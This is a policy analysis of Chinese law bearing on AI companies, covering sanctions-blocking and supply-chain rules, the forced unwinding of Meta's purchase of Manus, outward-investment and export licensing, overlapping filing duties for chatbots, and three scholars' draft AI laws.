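1. The Chinese company sends evidence to the commerce ministry, or the ministry opens a case itself.
2. The ministry collects documents, sends questionnaires, consults experts and may hold a hearing. Its procedures even allow inspections outside China, though these would be hard to carry out without the other country's consent.
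3. The American company can defend itself. If it refuses to cooperate, the ministry can decide on the evidence it has.
4. The ministry assesses the harm to supplies of materials, technology, capital, data and staff, and to flows of goods, money and information.
5. If the case succeeds, the government can restrict the American company's trade with China, its investment there, or its dealings with Chinese companies.

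Everyone in China must then apply these measures. A Chinese company that ignores them may lose access to government contracts or its right to send data abroad.

The Chinese chip maker would still not have its software. A threat of retaliation may persuade a supplier with large sales in China to seek an exemption from US rules, but it has little effect on one that has already lost the Chinese market. The American company cannot easily obey both governments. Akin advises companies in this position to explain themselves to the ministry early and ask for an exemption. Chinese customers can also sue. Zhong Lun cites a case in Nanjing in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign partner that had stopped paying because of another country's sanctions.

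A second regulation, published on 13 April, adds to China's powers against foreign companies that carry out foreign sanctions, according to Debevoise's *China's new blocking and supply chain regulations* (2026).

### What technology may leave China

Two licensing systems apply to technology exports. The older one uses a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. For restricted technology, the seller needs preliminary approval before negotiating terms, and then a licence for the signed contract. The second system, under the Export Control Law, covers dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. When the commerce and science ministries adjusted the catalogue in July 2025, they said in their notice that dual-use technology belongs under export control.

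The catalogue covers only some AI. According to Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, the entry on information processing restricts technology such as speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces only if it is specifically designed for Chinese or China's minority languages. Since 2020 the catalogue has also restricted technology for personalised recommendations, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok's US business. A general model that works in dozens of languages does not clearly fall under either entry.

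The technology export system fits open models especially badly. Han Kun notes that the regulations cover transfers abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and that officials supervise them mainly through contracts. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no buyer and no negotiated contract. Officials could try to treat publication as an export. If they didn't, a developer might need a licence to sell a model to one foreign company but not to publish it worldwide for free, which would be inconsistent.

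Export controls on minerals give China more leverage over foreign chip makers. Since 2023, exporters have needed licences for gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some specialised chips and optical parts. Han Kun lists strategic minerals among the main subjects of China's export-control policy in 2025. The wider list of dual-use goods that need licences grew by about 70 items in 2026, according to China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026).

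These controls also change with diplomacy. In October 2025 China announced rules under which officials would examine rare-earth exports for advanced chips and military AI case by case, and suspended them the next month during a trade truce with the US.

Since 15 September 2026, a State Council regulation on entry and exit has also allowed the commerce ministry and other departments to bar Chinese citizens from going abroad if they have broken export-control or technology-export rules and may endanger China's industrial or technological security. According to a legal commentary reposted in the Shenzhen digest, actual harm is not necessary and this kind of ban has no time limit. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, except in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation.

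### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

The foreign-investment security review covers deals that bring foreign money into China. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a buyer must file before any deal that would give it control of a business in a listed field, such as important internet products or key technologies. Owning more than half of the shares counts as control, as does a smaller stake with enough influence over management, staff, finances or technology. Officials have 15 working days for a preliminary check, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. They can then approve the deal, with or without conditions, or prohibit it.

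Manus is an AI agent that can write an app or do market research with little supervision. Its case is probably the first in which China publicly blocked a foreign purchase of an AI business under these rules.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Xiao Hong founds Beijing Butterfly Effect, whose engineers reportedly build the early version |
| 2023 | The founders set up a company in Singapore |
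| March 2025 | Manus launches |
| Mid-2025 | The headquarters and most of the staff in China move to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Manus announces that it is joining Meta |
| 8 January 2026 | The commerce ministry says it will investigate the deal |
| 27 April 2026 | The review office, which is part of the NDRC, prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to undo it |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus tells users that it is separating from Meta |
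| 8 October 2026 | Its parent company announces more than 500 million US dollars in new funding |

Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The review office had to treat this as foreign investment in China, but did not publicly explain how. Chambers offers a plausible explanation. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment made "directly or indirectly", and the office prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" rather than the shares of a particular company. Officials may have reasoned that the same product, technology and team had continued from Beijing to Singapore, and that buying the Singaporean company therefore meant indirectly taking control of something that began in China.

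In January, the commerce ministry had also mentioned rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment, China Daily reported. But the authorities have not announced that Manus broke any of those rules. The security review is the only confirmed legal basis for the order. A company cannot appeal a review decision to a higher agency or a court.

Zhou reasonably guesses that the office was worried about advanced agent technology, data linked to China, skilled staff and an attempt to avoid Chinese rules by moving to Singapore. Chambers argues that the decision also protects China's AI industry, because start-ups could otherwise use the country's engineers and cheap electricity to build a product and then sell it to an American rival. But founders may respond by leaving earlier, because the review office can claim much less when a company starts abroad and does little research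 in China.

Undoing the deal was difficult because it had closed in December and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The parties could return shares and delete data, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned about how Manus works.

In June, early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were planning to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Tencent would keep only a minority stake, a source told 林 (*腾讯洽购Manus？*, 2026). The final price is not public. All three investors also joined the October funding round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026).

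*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, argues that China has not banned AI companies from going abroad. The funding round partly supports this, since Manus could still raise a lot of money. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, had also led a $75 million round in 2025 and taken a board seat, and the April order concerned only the later acquisition. Chinese AI companies can therefore probably still take foreign money, but selling a whole company to an American technology giant now looks very risky.

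### The new rules on investing abroad

On 1 June 2026, five weeks after the Manus decision, the State Council published regulations on outward investment, which took effect on 1 July. They would make a move like Manus's harder from the start.

Article 13 forbids investors to move banned technology abroad by sending engineers, giving technical guidance or training foreign staff. For restricted technology, they need a licence first. The article closes a gap in the old system, under which a parent company could help its foreign subsidiary without signing a contract that officials would see. Han Kun points out that it does not create a new licence. Engineers whose work involves no listed technology can still move abroad.

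Article 15 creates a security review for investments abroad and for later sales of foreign assets. It applies to individuals living in China as well as companies, so officials could review a founder's sale of shares in a Singapore company even if both the buyer and the company were foreign. The law firm Morrison Foerster says this threatens "offshore washing", in which a start-up with Chinese roots reorganises abroad to escape Chinese rules. In June, the law firm Han Kun wrote that the detailed procedures did not exist and that some sellers had no formal way to ask for clearance in advance.

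The fines are small. A company that invests without the required approval or filing pays 0.1–0.5% of the investment, or up to 1% if it refuses to correct the problem. A forced sale of the foreign business would cost most companies far more.

The government's reasons for writing these regulations resemble the case for an AI law. The three agencies involved told Xinhua in an official interview that managing outward investment mainly through ministry rules no longer met the country's needs, and that higher-ranking legislation was urgent. The State Council solved that problem with an administrative regulation, so it did not have to wait for the legislature.

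### Foreign chips and state-funded data centres

China also limits which AI chips its own companies buy, mostly through instructions that regulators do not publish. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete reportedly had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

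The legal basis depends on who is buying. A government that pays for a data centre can reasonably decide which chips go into it. An agency would need authority from a higher-level rule to stop a private company from buying a legal product, but few companies would defy the CAC. Unpublished instructions are also easy to change without telling the public, so it is uncertain whether either instruction still applied in late 2026.

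The policy gives Chinese chip makers guaranteed customers, which they need to improve their products and software. It puts developers at a disadvantage if the domestic chips are slower or hard to obtain, though this disadvantage may shrink as the market changes. In June 2026 Jin Lei, an official at the industry ministry, said that running trained models was becoming more important relative to training them, according to MLex's *China pledges more support for AI, advanced computing to boost self-reliance* (2026). Running a model usually requires less powerful connections between chips than training one, so domestic chips may compete better there. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would reportedly use 160,000 Huawei chips, according to TechNode.

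Officials could restrict foreign chips more openly. They could use a network security review, as they did to stop some of Micron's sales, or the Foreign Trade Law. On 5 August 2026 the commerce ministry used that law to open a national-security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. The ministry is examining how much China depends on foreign products and whether domestic companies could replace them. The same questions would apply to AI chips, though no official has proposed investigating them. With an open investigation, companies would at least learn the reasons for a restriction before they ordered thousands of chips.

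### Why these rules fit badly in an AI law

Most supply-chain rules depend on the buyer, the technology's destination and China's relations with other countries, whereas a law on AI products would mainly regulate what a system does and how its developer tests it. The review office could still have blocked Manus's sale to Meta even if Manus had been a perfectly safe product.

The agencies are different too. The CAC runs the filing system for chatbots, while the commerce ministry and the NDRC decide most trade and investment cases. The CAC is only one of the 15 kinds of government department named in the supply-chain regulations. In May the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, also described the two subjects separately, placing the AI law under scientific innovation and foreign-related legislation under its own heading, according to Ji Chenghai.

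The government also has to change trade measures quickly. On the day it opened the printer investigation, the commerce ministry tightened controls on drone exports to the US and banned dealings with seven American organisations. A statute that needs several readings would not suit such details. Combining the two subjects could also harm companies that only want product approval, if lawmakers copied the secrecy and lack of appeal in security reviews.

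### The case for a link

The best argument for including supply chains in an AI law comes from Article 12 of the April regulations. It requires companies and research institutions to keep core technologies, and related information systems and data, "safe and controllable". The regulations don't specify how an AI developer should meet this duty, and they set no penalty for breaking it.

An AI law could set out practical steps for supply-chain security. A developer could keep a list of the outside models, datasets, software libraries and chips that its product depends on, and record where each came from. It could check open-source components for hidden backdoors before using them, and plan how to replace an important supplier. If it moved a model to a different type of chip, it could repeat its safety tests, because changes in hardware and number formats can slightly alter a model's answers.

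The US Federal Communications Commission has proposed that makers of communications equipment submit signed lists of their hardware and software components and update them within 30 days of a change. According to the Shenzhen digest, the commission expects this to cost less than 5,000 dollars per program and less than 10,000 per device. An AI product may cost more to document, since a model can contain traces of thousands of datasets and earlier models. A law could therefore start with products for hospitals, banks and power grids, where a hidden fault would do the most harm.

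Developers could reasonably object that volunteers maintain much open-source software and will not fill in a questionnaire for suppliers. It would be fairer to make the company that sells the finished product responsible for testing what it uses. The law would also have to fit with Article 13 of the supply-chain regulations, under which officials can act against anyone who breaks Chinese law while collecting information about supply chains in China. Companies will be reluctant to question their suppliers if they fear the questions are illegal, so a duty to vet suppliers should state clearly what a company may ask.

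The greater danger is that officials would take "controllable" to mean "Chinese". A component's origin does not determine whether it is safe, since domestic components can also have backdoors. Judging components by origin would help Chinese suppliers without necessarily making AI products safer. Applying the same security tests to domestic and foreign components would protect users better, and trade agencies could continue to make decisions about dependence on foreign suppliers.

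## One AI product under all six sets of rules

Earlier sections applied one area of rules at a time to the invented chatbot company in Chengdu, but a real company would face all six within a few months. Suppose the invented company trains its own model, rents chips from a data centre in nearby Jianyang, opens a chatbot to the public and sends some chat logs to its engineers in Singapore.

| Step | Main rules | Who is in charge | What the company prepares | Known time or cost |
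|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data and train | Data laws, Copyright Law, generative AI measures | CAC and police, with courts for copyright | Record of data sources, impact assessment for sensitive data | Price of any data licences |
| Review ethical risks | Ethics measures of 2026 | The company's own committee, supervised by MIIT and others | Ethics review, yearly report to a national platform | |
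| Rent chips | Ordinary contract | Local data and telecoms authorities, if it uses a public platform | Description of the planned use | Market price, minus any voucher |
| Secure the network | Cybersecurity Law | Police and CAC | Protection rank, emergency plan, logs | Logs kept for six months |
| Put the service online | Internet information measures of 2000 | Provincial telecoms authority | Licence if the service is commercial, filing if not | |
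| File the algorithm | Recommendation and deep synthesis rules | CAC | Self-assessment, description for the public | Due 10 working days after launch, then up to 30 for review |
| File the model | Generative AI measures | CAC's Sichuan office, then Beijing | Safety assessment, test questions, keywords, test accounts | About two months on average in Beijing |
| Open the Singapore office | Outward-investment rules | NDRC and commerce ministry | Approval or filing | |
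| Send chat logs there | Personal information law, export rules of 2024 | CAC | Impact assessment, plus a contract, certificate or security assessment | Certificate and security assessment last three years |
| Send technology there | Technology export catalogue | Provincial commerce department | Export licence, if the technology is listed | |

The only published average time is for filing the model. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut this average from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The Chengdu company can't assume that filing in Sichuan is as quick.

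The training data needs different checks depending on where it came from. In *AI企业出海（二）*, a guide for AI companies preparing to raise money, Liu, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun advise companies to check the licences of open datasets and not to bypass websites' defences against scraping. A company that buys data should check that everyone in the chain had permission to pass it on. If the company knew, or should have known, that the data contained trade secrets, it shares liability with the seller.

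A single transfer of files to engineers in Singapore can involve two regulators. The CAC is responsible for the chat logs. If the transfer also includes the model's source code or training framework, the company may need a licence from the provincial commerce department, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### Which agencies share the work

China has no dedicated AI regulator. Legal 500 describes a system in which the CAC coordinates and other bodies keep their existing responsibilities.

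| Body | Its part in the chatbot |
|---|---|
| CAC | Filings, content, labels and data exports |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network protection, fraud and deepfake crime |
| MIIT | Internet licences, industry standards and ethics review |
| Market regulator | Unfair competition and misleading claims about AI |
| NDRC and National Data Administration | Computing plans and data policy |
| Commerce ministry | Technology exports and, with the NDRC, foreign investment |
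| Health and financial regulators | Uses in hospitals and banks |
| Courts | Copyright, reputation and compensation |

These bodies coordinate mainly through joint rules and enforcement campaigns. In *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究*, Sheng, Liu and Yao (2026), three researchers at a police ministry institute, say the bodies share much less in daily work and describe the CAC, police and MIIT as information silos. A fake video, for example, is both harmful content for the CAC and possible evidence for the police. The researchers say this overlap can lead agencies to duplicate work or leave a case to someone else, but they don't count how often either happens.

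One proposal is to create a coordination office led by the CAC's Party body, with set thresholds for joint action. For instance, if a fake video reached a certain number of viewers, all three agencies would automatically start an emergency response. This seems more useful than another general promise to cooperate, because officials would know in advance when they had to act.

### Where the company repeats itself

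The most obvious duplication is inside the CAC. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists a safety self-assessment for the algorithm filing and a safety assessment report for the model filing. Liu and colleagues say the algorithm filing concerns how the algorithm works, while the model filing concerns the compliance of the whole service. The distinction is reasonable, but both reports have to describe much of the same technology and many of the same safeguards.

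One model can also need two algorithm filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and again as the technical supporter of products for businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

New features can require more paperwork. If the Chengdu company stores facial information on more than 100,000 people, it must register with the local CAC office, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*. If it adds a mode in which the chatbot acts as a friend, it must submit another safety assessment to the provincial office. Han Kun's summary of the final companion measures lists other triggers for an assessment, including a major technical change and, as in the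 draft, reaching 100,000 monthly users, which a company with 640,000 users could do quickly.

The stock market regulator may also ask about training data. Liu and colleagues found such questions in the regulator's reviews of several AI companies that wanted to list their shares, including Megvii and Zhipu. This repetition is easier to justify, because investors need to know whether a company could lose a lawsuit over its data.

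The ethics measures already contain a partial remedy. A company can skip the outside expert review of high-risk work if it has completed a CAC filing that included an ethics review.

### Where the rules pull in different directions

The friend mode causes the sharpest conflict over data. Under the companion measures, the company must check users' ages, recognise when someone is in extreme distress and, if a life is at risk, contact a guardian or emergency contact. To do this, it has to hold phone numbers it will almost never use and monitor users' conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, even when they only want company. But the Personal Information Protection Law requires it to collect as little data as its purpose needs. The law's exception for emergencies would cover calling a contact when a user's life is at risk, but it is a weaker basis for monitoring everyone else.

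Correcting the model can cause a similar problem. The generative AI measures require a provider to deal with illegal output and remove the fault through further training. The best example of the fault may be a user's conversation, but Liu and colleagues advise that companies may not train on data collected to provide a service without asking for consent again. The company can usually avoid this by having its staff write new examples.

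Rules on keeping and deleting records are harder to reconcile. When a user asks for deletion, the Personal Information Protection Law lets a company keep data for a period set by a law or an administrative regulation. The six-month period for network logs is set by a law, so the company may keep those logs. The labelling measures also require the company to keep records for six months when a user receives content without a visible label, but the measures rank below an administrative regulation, so it is unclear whether the company may refuse to delete those records.

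Copyright gives the company another reason to keep data. If it deleted its dataset to protect privacy, a novelist's claim could be harder to defend against.

Agents will add to these records. In their May 2026 policy document, the CAC, NDRC and MIIT propose exploring blockchain to trace an agent's important actions. Blockchain makes records hard to alter, which helps investigators but could prevent the company from deleting a user's data. It would be safer to put only a code on the blockchain and keep the personal details in a separate file.

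Better tracing has benefits. Procuratorate Daily reported that hidden labels helped investigators trace a cross-border fake news story in 12 hours, down from an average of 72. This was a single case, described by a university team that took part in it.

### What falls between the rules

Suppose the company also trains a stronger model and lets only its own programmers use it. The company must secure its network and may need an ethics review, but it does not have to file the model. Outside experts review only three kinds of high-risk work: systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health, models that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous systems in settings where safety is at stake. A model that writes software for the company's staff does not clearly fit any of these, even if it could break into other networks.

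The line between internal and public use is also unclear. Bit Wise reported hearing that regulators sometimes demand filings for products meant only for businesses. It also suggested that the stricter treatment of public chatbots could push companies towards business customers.

Apps built on someone else's model create another gap. If a clinic's software supplier uses the Chengdu model to answer patients' questions, it can register the app instead of filing a model. For registration, the Guangzhou guide requires test questions and blocked keywords but no safety assessment report. If the supplier adds its own medical database and instructions, the app could give dangerous advice that the original model would not. Updates may also go unexamined. In September and October 2026, the CAC announced a change to only one existing filing, though it may not announce purely technical updates.

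If a patient then takes the wrong dose, it is hard to say who should pay. Sheng and colleagues note that the generative AI measures make the provider responsible for content but do not define how much responsibility the developer of the underlying model shares. None of the four main sets of rules they examined sets out the responsibility of a user who manipulates the model with prompts.

Courts have started to fill this gap. In a case about a false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service, not a product, so the provider was liable only if it was at fault. According to Legal 500, the court expected the provider to take reasonable measures to improve accuracy, offer a way to correct errors and give clear warnings about the model's limits. Under this approach, the patient would have to show which company was at fault, with little access to either company's records.

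The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that responsibility depends on who controls the technology, who profits and who could foresee the harm. For the clinic's app, these may be different parties. The supplier controls the instructions and earns the fee, while the Chengdu company may know best how the model fails.

Agents make the problem worse because they take actions as well as answer questions. The May policy document separates decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may make alone. For example, an agent could compare prices on its own but would have to ask before paying. Companies could build products around these categories, but a policy document cannot determine who must compensate a third party when an agent ignores them.

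### What companies and lawyers complain about

Scholars told Caixin in October 2026 that companies had complained about repeated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and a heavy burden on small firms. This account is second-hand and includes no figures. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that with more than one "security assessment" system, "companies will inevitably be confused".

Officials have partly accepted the criticism. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' costs. According to Beijing's figures, the city halved the average wait by giving companies better guidance, so some of the delay critics complained about was probably avoidable.

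There is less evidence that filing keeps good products off the market. The technology news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that only about 45% of China's 305 models had completed filing, but 60 of those models came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to launch them. Many services do pass, and the number filed has risen from 190 in August 2024 to 1,245. A company that does not pass can change its model and try again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

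The complaint about small companies is convincing even without a survey. A start-up with ten employees needs the same 10,000 blocked keywords and monthly updates to its test questions as Alibaba. It can avoid part of this work by building on a model that another company has filed. But Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi (2026), two lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, say in *企业AI备案了吗？* that companies often give too little thought to whether they can launch straight after connecting to a model. Many companies also cannot easily conclude that the rules don't apply to them. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to assume that almost any information service for the public may count as able to influence opinion.

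The ethics measures help small companies more directly by encouraging local governments to set up centres that carry out reviews for companies without the staff to do their own.

### Which problems need a statute

Agencies could remove most of the duplication themselves. Both kinds of filing end up with the CAC, so it could ask for one description of the company, the model and the safeguards, and add questions only where the two filings differ. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article in a university journal, also proposes that agencies share filing information and tell applicants clearly what is missing from a file.

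The table gives the lowest-ranking change that could plausibly solve each problem, inferred from the existing limits on ministries and the State Council.

| Problem | Lowest-ranking change |
|---|---|
| Two safety reports to the CAC | New CAC form |
| Ministries repeating each other's reviews | Joint ministry rule |
| Records that one rule protects and another lets users delete | State Council regulation |
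| No outside tests for powerful internal models | State Council regulation, if it is to carry large fines |
| Deleting personal data from a trained model | Law |
| Compensation for harm by an agent when nobody was at fault | Law |

A statute could deal with all six, but only the last two clearly need one. The legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng told Legal Daily that China should in time give the rules on filing and safety assessment a higher legal rank and define the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. The State Council could raise the rank of those rules by issuing a regulation. To define responsibilities, courts can develop the existing rules on fault, for instance by holding a company responsible for giving its agent access to far more than a task required. But courts cannot make a careful company pay damages, because the Civil Code allows liability without fault only where a law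 provides for it.

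## How experts' draft laws would join the areas

No official text shows how a statute would deal with these problems, but Chinese scholars have written at least three complete drafts of an AI law. Although the drafts have no legal force, they are useful evidence because the scholars had to decide how to fit data, copyright, safety and liability into one document.

### Three drafts and their authors

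| Draft | Main institutions | Released | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), later with many others | August 2023, April 2024 and March 2025 | 73 articles in version 1.0 |
| Scholars' draft | China University of Political Science and Law and six other institutions | March 2024 | 96 articles |
| Zhejiang draft | Zhejiang University | September 2026 | 99 articles in eight chapters |

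Zhou Hui of CASS, a state research institute, leads the team behind the Model AI Law. Legal Daily gives the dates of its three versions. The second added detail on open-source AI and intellectual property, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The third, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, has 30 named authors and added protection for whistleblowers and regular checks on whether existing rules still suit the technology. The Model Law's article numbers below refer to version 1.0, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023).

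Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) circulated the scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, for discussion. Seven experts wrote it. Six work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, works at a research institute under the industry ministry.

The Zhejiang team presented its draft on 24 September 2026. It had cut the text down from 174 articles in five rounds of revision over almost six months and visited more than 20 AI and internet companies, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Public accounts of this draft focus on how it would grade AI systems, so the comparison by article number covers the two older drafts.

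### Organised by activity, with the six areas inside

Both older drafts divide most duties among people who develop AI, people who provide it to others and people who use it, instead of having a chapter for each of the six areas. Their chapters on promoting the industry come closest to the State Council's list, with articles on computing, algorithms and data.

Several of the drafters explained this choice in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a set of short essays by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024). Han Xuzhi, who worked on the scholars' draft, argued that splitting an AI law into rules on data, computing and algorithms would defeat its purpose and blur the line between it and existing internet law. Zheng Zhifeng, another of its drafters, wanted the law to include what already works and leave gaps where experts still disagree, which separate laws could fill later. Zheng's main example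 was property rights in data. Both views fit the most likely reading of the official plan, a general law with separate legislation around it.

| Area | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Support for public data (18), new deadline for deleting users' data when a service closes (48) | Support for public data (20–21), privacy duties mostly from existing law (34), quality of training data (45) |
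| Computing | Support for public computing (16), no duties for owners | New duties for operators (15), new power to replace a failing operator (16) |
| Algorithms | Explanations (36), filing (44–45), new audit every two years (46) | New risk assessment for all AI products and services (42), labels (48) |
| Intellectual property | General promises only (10, 14) | New copyright exception for training (24), default owner of AI output (36) |
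| Cybersecurity | Tests before release (33), incident notices (34), security review under existing rules (52) | Checks on open-source components (41), reports of major incidents (43) |
| Supply chains | No article by name, but countermeasures against foreign restrictions (59–60) | "Trustworthy" hardware (15, 51), countermeasures (79), foreign investment left to existing law (49) |

The scholars' draft makes its biggest change in copyright. Under Article 24, a developer could train on a copyrighted work without permission or payment if the training served a different purpose from the original, did not interfere with the work's normal use and did not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the source of the data conspicuously.

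Cheng defended this by pointing to a shortage of good Chinese data. Her institute found that Chinese developers mostly trained on foreign open-source datasets, because copyright made it hard to collect commercial material and academic papers at home. This is a strong argument for some kind of exception, but Article 24 would leave courts to decide when a model that competes with authors harms them "unreasonably", which is the hardest question. The duty to mark sources would at least help novelists find out that a developer had used their books.

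Copyright entered the Model Law project later. In 2024, Zhou Hui favoured combining free use with statutory licences, under which a developer pays but does not need permission. The 2025 academic proposal included fair-use rules for training open-source models, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025).

Both drafts would change the rules on personal information less than developers might hope. Neither adds a legal ground for training AI on this information or settles whether a trained model contains it. Article 34 of the scholars' draft would tighten the rules slightly by requiring consent or another legal basis before anyone uses AI to analyse a person's habits, health or finances. But Zhou Hui has suggested reducing companies' duties to protect personal information while they develop foundation models, which are large models that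 others can adapt for many purposes.

Article 16 of the scholars' draft would give a provincial department an unusually strong takeover power. If a computing centre faced serious risks or its operator could no longer run it, the department could appoint another company to take over. That could keep a hospital's AI system working after its cloud company went bankrupt. But the article sets no time limit and does not mention compensation, which could deter private investors.

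The supply-chain articles have a similar weakness. They call for "secure and trustworthy" equipment but do not define the phrase, just as the supply-chain regulations do not define "controllable". Neither draft incorporates the rules on licensing technology exports or reviewing foreign deals.

On cybersecurity, the Model Law has a useful idea that resembles a product recall. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI tool leaks patients' records because of a fault in the underlying model. Under Article 34, the model's developer would have to warn every other company that provides the model and suspend the product until the problem was solved. This would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for an open model.

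### Three ways to sort AI by risk

All three teams would regulate some AI more strictly than the rest, but they would choose it differently. Under the Model Law, a national regulator would draw up a "negative list" of products and services based on how important they are and how much harm they could do if someone attacked or misused them.

Article 50 of the scholars' draft creates a category of "critical AI". It covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft gives no numbers for these levels, and it is unclear whether a model must reach all three. If it must, a very powerful model with only a few hundred users inside one company might not qualify on this basis.

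The Zhejiang draft would compare what a system can do, how reliable its judgment is and what someone wants to use it for, instead of using a single scale.

| Scale | Levels | What assessors would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (能) | Assistance, limited automation, high automation, autonomous action | Independence, access to tools, ability to run continuously and change its surroundings |
| Cognitive maturity (智) | Basic, average, fairly high, highly controlled | Accuracy, knowing when it is unsure, correcting errors, letting a person take over |
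| Task (事) | Low, ordinary or high impact | Who could be hurt, how badly, how many, and whether the harm is reversible |

Problems arise when a system's abilities don't match its task. A system that can act for hours without help but cannot detect when something has gone wrong may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but dangerous for monitoring patients. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, told Red Star News that a weak system need not be scrapped if someone can give it a simpler task. The draft presumes that tasks involving health, liberty, major property, schooling, jobs, law enforcement or public safety have a high impact. It also bans some uses outright, whatever their score.

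In the June essay *中國人工智能立法*, Sun Xiaoxia (2026) criticises laws that start from a list of risks. Sun argues that the EU's AI Act focuses mainly on the field of use and the effect on people's rights, and gives too little weight to the system's abilities. Regulators may then be too strict with simple systems and too lenient with highly autonomous ones that work across many fields. This criticism is only partly fair to the EU, whose law also has separate duties for general-purpose models, but it applies well to a fixed list of sensitive sectors.

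Another of Sun's arguments is weaker. People often fear bias, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence together, and Sun points out that several risks are less likely to occur at once than any one alone. That is true, but regulators can have a reason to act even if not every risk occurs. The chance that at least one occurs is at least as high as the chance of any single one.

The Zhejiang scheme would also be hard to apply. Sun says the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result should affect compensation. Assessors would have to repeat the assessment for each version, use and setting. A company that updates its model every few weeks could have more paperwork than it does now, unless small updates needed only a quick check.

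### Permits for a few activities, filing for the rest

The Model Law has the most detailed licensing system. A company could neither develop nor provide anything on the negative list without a permit. To get one, it would go through the following steps:

1. Show that it is a legal entity established in mainland China, that a Chinese citizen is in charge, and that it has suitable staff, money and premises.
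2. Submit a safety assessment, technical documents, and its plans for managing quality, data security, ethics and emergencies.
3. Wait up to 10 working days for a preliminary check and then up to 45 days for a decision, which the regulator could extend by 10 days.
4. Receive a permit for a fixed period and display its number, or a written explanation of the refusal.
5. Apply again if a technical change, a new use or a new group of users altered the risks.

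Under Article 63 of this early draft, the fine for working without a permit could reach 4% of the previous year's revenue. The article refers to the wrong article for the ban on working without a permit.

The permit covers development as well as public release, so a regulator could require one for a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The current filing rules mostly don't cover such models. Under the citizenship rule, foreign companies could offer a listed product in China only through a local company headed by a Chinese citizen.

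Under version 1.0, providers of anything off the list would have to file within 10 working days after launch. A chatbot off the list could therefore open to the public before any official had tested it, a large change from the CAC's practice. Zhou Hui described an even lighter rule for version 2.0, under which only services above a certain number of users would have to file and companies that only did research would be exempt.

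Critics soon saw that the contents of the list would determine how much AI needed a licence. In DigiChina's 2023 forum on the draft, Jason Zhou of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI called it "hazy" about which capabilities were high-risk and said it did not explain how the list would relate to existing ethics reviews. Zhou Hui partly addressed these concerns in a 2024 essay. He wrote that the team preferred a list to a general grading system because unclear risk levels would make it hard for companies to plan and would raise their costs. A published list would be easier to follow, but the regulator would write it after lawmakers had voted for the Model Law, so they would not know how much AI they were putting under licence. Companies would see the list at least six months before the law took effect.

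### One regulator or many

The drafts differ most clearly on who should be in charge. Under Article 12 of the Model Law, a new National AI Office would write rules, issue permits, monitor risks and investigate violations, with help from other departments. Zhou Hui argued that a single authority would avoid "nine dragons managing the water" (九龙治水), a Chinese expression for many agencies with overlapping powers.

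The scholars' draft keeps the existing ministries. Article 58 adds a national coordination mechanism above them, and Article 59 gives each ministry responsibility for AI in its own field. Cheng wanted the law to leave room for later changes to government agencies. Keeping the ministries would make the law easier to pass, since none would lose its powers. But the draft calls all these bodies "the main oversight departments for AI", so a company that has to report an incident to "the main oversight department" may not know which body that is.

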